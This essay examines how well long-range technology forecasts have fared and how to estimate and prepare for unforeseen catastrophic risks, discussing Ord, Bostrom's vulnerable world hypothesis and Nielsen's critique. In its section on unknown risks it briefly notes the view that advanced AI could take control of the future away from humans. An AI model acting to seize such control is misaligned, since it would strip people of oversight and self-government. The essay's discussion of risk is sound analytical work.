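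Expert opinion did worst among the methods that Mullins could test on a reasonable number of forecasts, with 10 successes out of 61, or 16 per cent. Extending numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21 per cent of the time and concluded that every method beat it. But expert opinion scored below that estimate, and the test showed only that it was not clearly worse than guessing. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the low score may reflect that study more than expert forecasting in general.

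These experts erred in both directions. Excluding a few extreme cases, the events that did occur came on average about six years earlier than the experts had forecast. Most of the other events they forecast had not occurred at all. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. Experts who say "not for fifty years" and are wrong within two therefore illustrate only one of the two kinds of error.

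### How sure the forecasters were

Ord's argument depends more on how often experts are right when they are sure than on how often they are right overall. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list, but this can be read in more than one way. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that odds of 5 to 1 mean a probability of 83 per cent, so Kahn and Wiener must have considered everything on the main list more likely than that. On this reading, they should have got at least 83 out of 100 right, but they got about 45.

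Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were very poorly calibrated, but they erred in the opposite direction from Newcomb's, confidently predicting things that did not happen. Nearly all the forecasts in these studies predict that something will appear, because people who list future technologies seldom include ones they don't expect. The studies therefore test enthusiasts' forecasts far more than sceptics', and they don't directly estimate how often a confident "impossible" turns out to be wrong.

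There are a few exceptions. Kott and Perconti's list includes defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon's statement that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. They also mention a study of mental health care, begun in 1981, in which forecasters expected nine of 18 possible developments and did not expect the rest. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 judgements had proved right. This is respectable, but 18 judgements are far too few to estimate an error rate of 1 per cent.

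In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Asking for probabilities avoids having to guess how sure people were. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers with what had happened by 2022.

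One measure of forecasting skill is how often forecasters gave an event that happened a higher probability than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead and generalists 0.89. Both groups found borders harder to forecast, scoring 0.86 even at 5 years. Specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons grew with time, but they had no advantage on borders.

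These scores show that some things can be foreseen 25 years ahead. They are less impressive than they look, because they measure only ranking. A forecaster who gave Pakistan a 2 per cent chance and Ireland 1 per cent would get full credit for that pair. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the samples were small and the participants rushed. The forecasters were asked who would obtain a weapon that already existed. The same skill at ranking countries would not have enabled someone in 1920 to foresee the weapon itself.

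### Science-fiction writers and a generous marker

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well reasonably thoughtful people predict the future if they aren't famous for having been right. He commissioned Arb Research to examine the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The researchers searched about a third of it and scored the predictions they found. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports Karnofsky's summary of the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead, in which "difficult" predictions are those that went beyond the trends of the time or were oddly specific.

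| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also predicted that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's record, thought Heinlein's was really bad, and found Clarke's solid but harder to judge. Clarke, who had collected examples of other people's failures of nerve and imagination, got slightly more of his own predictions wrong than right.

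Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine" and concludes that forecasts about AI deserve attention even if they are no better than these. That seems a fair answer to people who consider all long-range forecasting worthless. But counting the ambiguous predictions as misses would lower Asimov's success rate to 35 per cent and Clarke's to 40. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions were difficult, purely technical and clearly dated. Of these, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous.

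Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computing, has received very different scores depending on who was grading him. He has put his own accuracy at 78 per cent. In outside assessments that Karnofsky cites, about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, while for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Another reviewer put his accuracy at 7 per cent, and complained that he assumed exponential trends would continue and interpreted the data in his own favour. The scores differ partly because they cover different sets of predictions, but also because the graders disagree about what counts as being right.

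### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study by Mullins for Open Philanthropy, hoped to learn how far long-range forecasts can be trusted. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that we can learn little from the historical record.

Vague wording causes much of the difficulty in checking old forecasts. A 1964 RAND study predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. The study also predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942, so the checkers could only assume that they had misunderstood the prediction. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Mullins found two sources for the number of Americans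 aged 14 and over in 2000, and they disagreed substantially.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so readers usually can't tell whether they were overconfident. Being right half the time is good calibration for someone who claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but not for someone who claimed 90. Readers usually can't tell how hard the forecasts were either, and anyone can build up a good record by predicting the obvious. A poll of educated people at the time would have given a standard for comparison, but hardly anyone took one. Mullins used random guessing as a baseline, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing.

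Most of the forecasters had little reason to be careful, because nobody had arranged to check their answers. The studies also cannot show why some forecasts did better, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random. Trend extrapolation may have scored well because people used it for steadier subjects. Forecasters today may do better than the futurists of 1967 if they have learned from Tetlock's work to start from how often similar things have happened.

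These objections make it unwise to quote any of the percentages as the accuracy of technology forecasts. They weaken the finding that confident forecasters can be wrong very often less, since nobody disputes that most of Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" innovations failed to arrive on time. It is less certain that forecasters are better at predicting computing. Computing forecasts were more accurate in several sets of forecasts, but they may just have been easier to get right.

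### Inventions that nobody forecast

All these studies measure what share of forecasts came true. Someone worried about unforeseen capabilities needs to know what share of the things that happened had been forecast, which can be a very different number. Suppose forecasters predict 100 important technologies and 76 of them appear, a success rate of 76 per cent. If 80 important technologies appeared in that period, the forecasters predicted 95 per cent of them, but if 760 appeared, they predicted only 10 per cent.

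Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than any difficulty in grading the forecasts. They warn that a country that fails to anticipate a critical technology may be catastrophically surprised by an enemy who has it. They could not have learned much about the worst surprises from their own sample, because they left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and anything too sensitive to judge from public sources.

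A fairer test would be to list important inventions without considering whether anyone had predicted them, then search a fixed collection of earlier forecasts for each one. The researcher would still have to decide whether a forecast as loose as Wells's prediction of atomic bombs counts as a match.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, avoided this problem by examining historical trends instead of forecasts. It looked at 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, for sudden jumps far beyond the earlier rate of progress. It measured each jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 60 at once, the jump counted as about 30 years.

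The group found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure, and 53 others whose jumps were smaller or less certain. The ten include an early transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, and the first nuclear weapons. The jump in explosive energy per kilogram from nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. A military planner in 1940 could not have predicted them by extending the trend in chemical explosives.

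So very large jumps do happen, but the study cannot show how common they are, because the researchers looked partly for trends in which they or others already suspected a jump. This is another case of selection bias. Whether there was a jump also depends on what is measured. The first atomic bombs were so expensive that the cost of a given amount of explosive energy may not have fallen suddenly. Aircraft had seemed impossible to many experts, but once they existed, their speed records rose fairly steadily.

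The size of a jump also doesn't determine whether it surprises people. The Atlantic cable was a large jump, but engineers and investors had discussed it in public for years before it carried a message. Claude Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months over the hacking trend surprised people, though it was far too small to appear on AI Impacts' list.

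## Estimating and preparing for dangers nobody has thought of

Anyone who divides money or attention among dangers has to decide what to do about the ones nobody has thought of. Leaving them out treats their probability as zero, which is hard to defend after the discovery of fission. The alternative is to estimate the probability of something nobody can describe, and very few people have tried.

### The published estimates

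In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that unforeseen risks of human origin will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks with infinite impact*, estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that "unknown consequences" will have an infinite impact over the same period. Their "infinite impact" is roughly what Ord calls an existential catastrophe.

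| Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen or unknown risks | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | Between 0 and 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 3 million |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 770,000 |

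The estimates in the two columns are close for asteroids, on which astronomers have plenty of data. They differ by a factor of about 33 for unforeseen risks and more than 300 for engineered pandemics, so naming a danger does not necessarily make its probability easy to estimate. The overlap on AI is weak evidence of agreement because Pamlin and Armstrong's range is so wide. Armstrong and Ord were also colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so their judgements were probably not independent.

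The answer also depends on how bad the outcome has to be. Pamlin and Armstrong estimate a 5 per cent chance that an unknown danger will cause a disaster severe enough to set off a chain of events that might end in an infinite impact. This is fifty times their other figure.

Probabilities over a century are easy to misread. Pamlin and Armstrong point out that a 1 per cent chance each year becomes 63.4 per cent over a hundred years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Ord's 1 in 30 over a century is equivalent to about 1 in 3,000 each year.

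None of these figures for unknown dangers comes from data. Pamlin and Armstrong acknowledge that no data exist and use experts' best guesses to get a preliminary order of magnitude. Aird argues in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that such estimates may be uncertain by orders of magnitude even after a great deal of research. If an estimate is as high as 1 in 30, the true risk could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher, because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, attributes the difficulty to a lack of precedents, since human extinction would take events that have been very rare or have never happened.

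Some philosophers have tried to estimate the total risk of extinction without listing its causes. Subtracting the known risks from that total would leave the risk from dangers nobody has thought of. The doomsday argument treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If the eventual total were 100 trillion, we would be among the first 0.1 per cent. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so on this argument a smaller total and an earlier end are more likely. Pamlin and Armstrong mention a similar argument that we see no alien civilisations because, perhaps, they usually destroy themselves before they spread through the galaxy. Pamlin and Armstrong call such methods very speculative. Subtracting the known risks also adds the errors in estimating them.

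### Whether newer dangers really are larger

Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* argues that undiscovered dangers may be worse than the known ones, because Ord's risk estimates rise from asteroids to nuclear war to engineered pandemics and AI.

Dickens separates dangers that are already possible but unnoticed, as nuclear winter was until the 1980s, from those that depend on future technology. He thinks people could find some of the first kind by looking harder, but doubts that this would help them find the second. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that people had identified the risks from advanced AI and nanotechnology before either existed.

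One weakness of the argument is that the pattern is a trend in the opinions of one careful person, Ord, and not in how often catastrophes have happened. A more serious objection, which Dickens considers, is that poorly understood dangers may look larger than they are.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how this could happen. If something has not occurred in n periods, and nothing else is known about it, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next period. Humans have lived with asteroids for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives an asteroid catastrophe a 1 in 2,002 chance in the next century. It gives a one-century-old danger a 1 in 3 chance. Even if the two dangers were equally unlikely, the newer one would look more than 600 times as likely.

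Nobody estimates existential risks this crudely, but Ord made a similar point in an interview. An asteroid impact seems less likely to end humanity once we consider how long humanity has survived. We have no such record of surviving newer dangers, so we can't lower their probabilities in the same way.

Dickens replies that for some dangers we have evidence besides the record of survival. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. This answers the objection well for nuclear weapons, but not for a danger nobody has named, because nobody can look for its near misses. The objection is therefore stronger against Ord's figure for unforeseen risks than against most of his other figures.

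Ord went no higher than 1 in 30 mainly because he expects people to take more care by the time new dangers arrive. Dickens answers that this may happen only because some people start worrying now. Dickens finds one objection most convincing: advanced AI matters more than any unknown danger, since it could take control of the future away from humans, and few other technologies could. A well-behaved AI might also deal with the unknown dangers.

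A large unknown risk does not automatically justify spending more to reduce risk. Dickens cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who showed that under certain assumptions a higher chance of extinction makes it less worthwhile to work on preventing it. One possible reason is that the future being saved is shorter. A civilisation that survives today's threat can expect about ten more centuries if the remaining dangers add up to 1 in 10 per century, and about a thousand if they add up to 1 in 1,000. Preventing the same catastrophe today therefore saves about a hundred times as many expected centuries in the safer world. Dickens doubts some of Ng's assumptions, including that a single investment can reduce the risk permanently.

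### A model for illustration

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often new dangerous capabilities might appear. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that new classes of catastrophic capability arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. Suppose also that three have arrived in the last 100 years: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, and AI systems that can break into well-defended networks. The rate is then 0.03 a year, and the expected number in the next 50 years is 1.5. Under these assumptions the chance of seeing none is e^(−1.5), so the chance of at least one is

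1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.78, or 78 per cent.

Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Expected number in 50 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes in the last 100 years | 1.5 | 78% |
| One class | 0.5 | 39% |
| Five classes | 2.5 | 92% |
| Three classes, but the rate now halves | 0.75 | 53% |
| Three classes, with one decade at ten times the rate | 4.2 | Over 98% |

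Any of these counts is easy to defend. Someone who thinks biological weapons are too old to include, and that hacking is not yet catastrophic, would count only nuclear weapons. Counting hydrogen bombs separately from the first atomic bombs, and genetically engineered germs separately from natural ones, would give five. Even if everyone agreed on three, that is too few events to estimate the underlying rate precisely. Three events are statistically compatible with an average of anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8 per century, which puts the chance of at least one in 50 years between 27 and 99 per cent.

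The assumption of a constant rate is just as doubtful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. About 200 days then separate the discovery of fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still think at their normal speed, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Mathematics and computing would advance much faster than fields that need slow experiments, so the last row of the table probably overstates how quickly new physical weapons would appear.

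The model also counts capabilities whether or not anyone foresaw them. In every documented case in the earlier sections, someone had at least partly conceived of the capability beforehand. If one new class in five were missing from every list, the expected number of unlisted classes in 50 years would be 0.3 rather than 1.5, and the chance of at least one would be 26 per cent.

Not every capability leads to a catastrophe, either. If three unforeseen classes of capability arrived in the next century and each had a 1 in 90 chance of ending civilisation for good, the total would be close to Ord's 1 in 30. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure would require about 1 in 3,000 for each. Stating the estimates this way clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it.

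### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also pictures invention as a series of draws, in which humanity takes balls out of a giant urn and cannot put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

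He illustrates the danger with a different history of nuclear physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to work out why. It could not have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world, so somebody would soon have destroyed a city.

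In these terms, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, which will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world first moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
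- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, now about 1.2 billion, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. This is well short of extinction. An easily made weapon is only one possible cause. A new technology could also give great powers a reason to attack first, or give millions of people a reason to do small harms that add up to a disaster. An experiment might also go wrong in a way its designers had not imagined. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

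### Policing, world government and their dangers

Bostrom rejects stopping technology altogether, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also expects little from reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He suggests that halving their number would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere within several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three powers of ten, that reduces the risk by about 10 per cent, and if it is spread over six, by about 5 per cent.

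He concludes that only two changes would protect civilisation against such dangers in general. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme version, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate, because policing individuals would not stop governments from attacking one another.

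Neither system could be ready quickly, so waiting for a specific danger to appear might leave too little time. Bostrom notes that during the Cold War everyone accepted nuclear war as a real danger, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

Bostrom himself raises the obvious objection that total surveillance could enable tyranny, by protecting a despotic government from rebellion or letting a majority suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He says his paper does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. A permanent worldwide tyranny would itself count as an existential catastrophe, so the two risks being compared are of the same kind. If surveillance reduced the chance of devastation from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but created a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, most people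 would be right to refuse it.

The history of biological weapons strengthens the objection. Surveillance by the state gives no protection when the state itself is building the weapon. The Soviet government watched its citizens closely while running an enormous secret germ weapons programme.

An authority able to suppress dangerous research everywhere could also slow progress by suppressing useful research, and competition between countries would no longer correct its mistakes. It might even block discoveries that people would need for defence, because deep knowledge can usually be used for both good and harm.

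Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom's urn makes invention look more random than it is. He would map the space of possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part. But a mechanic works on a finished machine of a familiar type. A map of future technology would have to include intermediate inventions and phenomena that nobody has yet found, so it would probably be least reliable where it mattered most. It could still help with technologies that are only a step or two away.

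He also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who loses her father to political violence and later invites aliens to invade the earth. The idea is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how common such people are. By Bostrom's own reasoning, the effect would also be modest. If halving the number of would-be destroyers reduces the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should increase the risk by a similarly small amount.

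### Recipes for ruin and the supply of safety

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) focuses on "recipes for ruin", simple instructions for immense destruction that people could easily carry out and governments could hardly control.

Nielsen gives an example of how a civilisation could fail to suspect that such a recipe exists. His imagined planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain covered by a thin protective layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use its oxygen. With a little oxygen and an intense spark, somebody might start a fire that spread across the deserts. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. If the chemistry is right, the inhabitants could have learned almost nothing about the danger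 from their planet's long history without fire.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely, and regards the two as ends of a spectrum. In his later essay, he says that the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten the species, and that by 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes that much smaller groups could now plausibly cause world-changing destruction through bioengineering. Aum Shinrikyo's failures and the novices' poor results in the laboratory trial suggest that he may be too pessimistic about the present.

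The harm a recipe can do also depends on the world around it. A germ spreads less among people who are already immune, and a fire does less damage where buildings resist it. Nielsen therefore wants societies to increase what he calls the supply of safety. As of 2014, Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including fireproof materials, alarms and inspections. These measures reduce the harm from fires without limiting what a match can light. The spending comes to over $900 a person, more than six times what Bostrom's surveillance would cost per person.

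Markets supply some kinds of safety well. Customers notice when aeroplanes crash, and airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on people other than the customer, as with polluted rivers. A danger nobody has thought of is an extreme case, because no customer can ask for protection from it.

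Nielsen suggests a tax on AI companies for the harm their products do, which would give them a financial reason to prevent it. He finds the surveillance Bostrom describes Orwellian but thinks some form of monitoring may be necessary, so he wants to design systems that the people in charge cannot easily abuse. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could check encrypted orders for dangerous sequences without decrypting them. He admits that nobody is close to a complete plan.

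Fire is a more favourable case than the dangers he worries about. Cities learned to control it after many fires, most of them small enough to survive and study, whereas a recipe for ruin might not give people any survivable disasters to learn from.

### Preparations that need no named danger

Some measures would help against many dangers, including ones nobody has imagined. Pamlin and Armstrong recommend sensors and surveillance that could detect trouble early. Better monitoring might have helped after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Meselson's team could not trace the source until 13 years later. Investigators with access to the hospitals could have traced it within weeks and exposed the Soviet programme long before Pasechnik defected. But they would have been too late to save most of the 68 people who died, and the Soviet government would probably have kept them out. Early detection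 is worth more when a disease spreads from person to person. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner is 32 times smaller.

General resilience means being able to keep going or recover whatever the cause of the damage. If the British government had built up a year's reserve of wheat after Crookes's warning in 1898, German submarines would have been much less of a threat to the country's bread in 1917, even if nobody planning the granaries had thought of submarines. The same grain would have helped after a failed harvest. Large food stores would also have been useful in a nuclear winter, decades before anyone knew that one was possible. In an example from Pamlin and Armstrong, preparing to survive a supervolcano would probably help after an asteroid impact too, whereas a spacecraft that deflects asteroids is no use against a volcano. However, resilience does little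 against something that kills everybody.

Another approach is to develop defences before the weapons they protect against. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, though he concedes that this makes sense only if people have some clue to which technologies will be dangerous before they invent them. There were plenty of clues that bombing would be dangerous. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that detected ships by the radio waves they reflected. If governments had developed the idea into radar in the 1920s, British ministers might have been less afraid of bombers in 1938. But radar could also be used for attack, and in 1943 it helped British bomber crews find Hamburg in the dark. Some defences are harder to turn into weapons. Cleaner air in buildings, for instance, would reduce the spread of many airborne germs,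 including ones that nobody has identified.

In a staged release, discoverers share their finding first with those who can prepare for it, and with everyone else later. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and gained a few weeks before a rival model caught up. Szilard wanted something similar in 1939. If Joliot-Curie had shared his neutron measurements only with a trusted group, the German government would have had one less prompt to start work on uranium. The delay would probably have been short, because fission was already public and several physicists had independently thought of a chain reaction. The group could also have left out people it needed. Frisch and Peierls, who worked out that a bomb could be small enough for an aeroplane, were refugees whom the British authorities did not trust with secret work on radar.

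Finally, people can hold money in reserve. Dickens suggests a fund that would invest for decades or centuries and spend only when the chance of catastrophe seemed high enough. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1 million would grow to about $11.5 million in 50 years. Insurers already do something like this on a short timescale. Pamlin and Armstrong describe a rule that requires them to hold enough capital for a 199 in 200 chance of surviving the coming year, whatever the losses turn out to be. A 1 in 200 chance of failure each year adds up to about 39 per cent over a century.

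Deciding when to spend the money is the hard part, because it requires the same unreliable estimates. A fund for neglected dangers might well have given Szilard the £2,000 he wanted in the 1930s to test all 92 elements, including uranium. He might then have discovered several years before the war that a chain reaction was possible, which would have given Germany more time to build a bomb.
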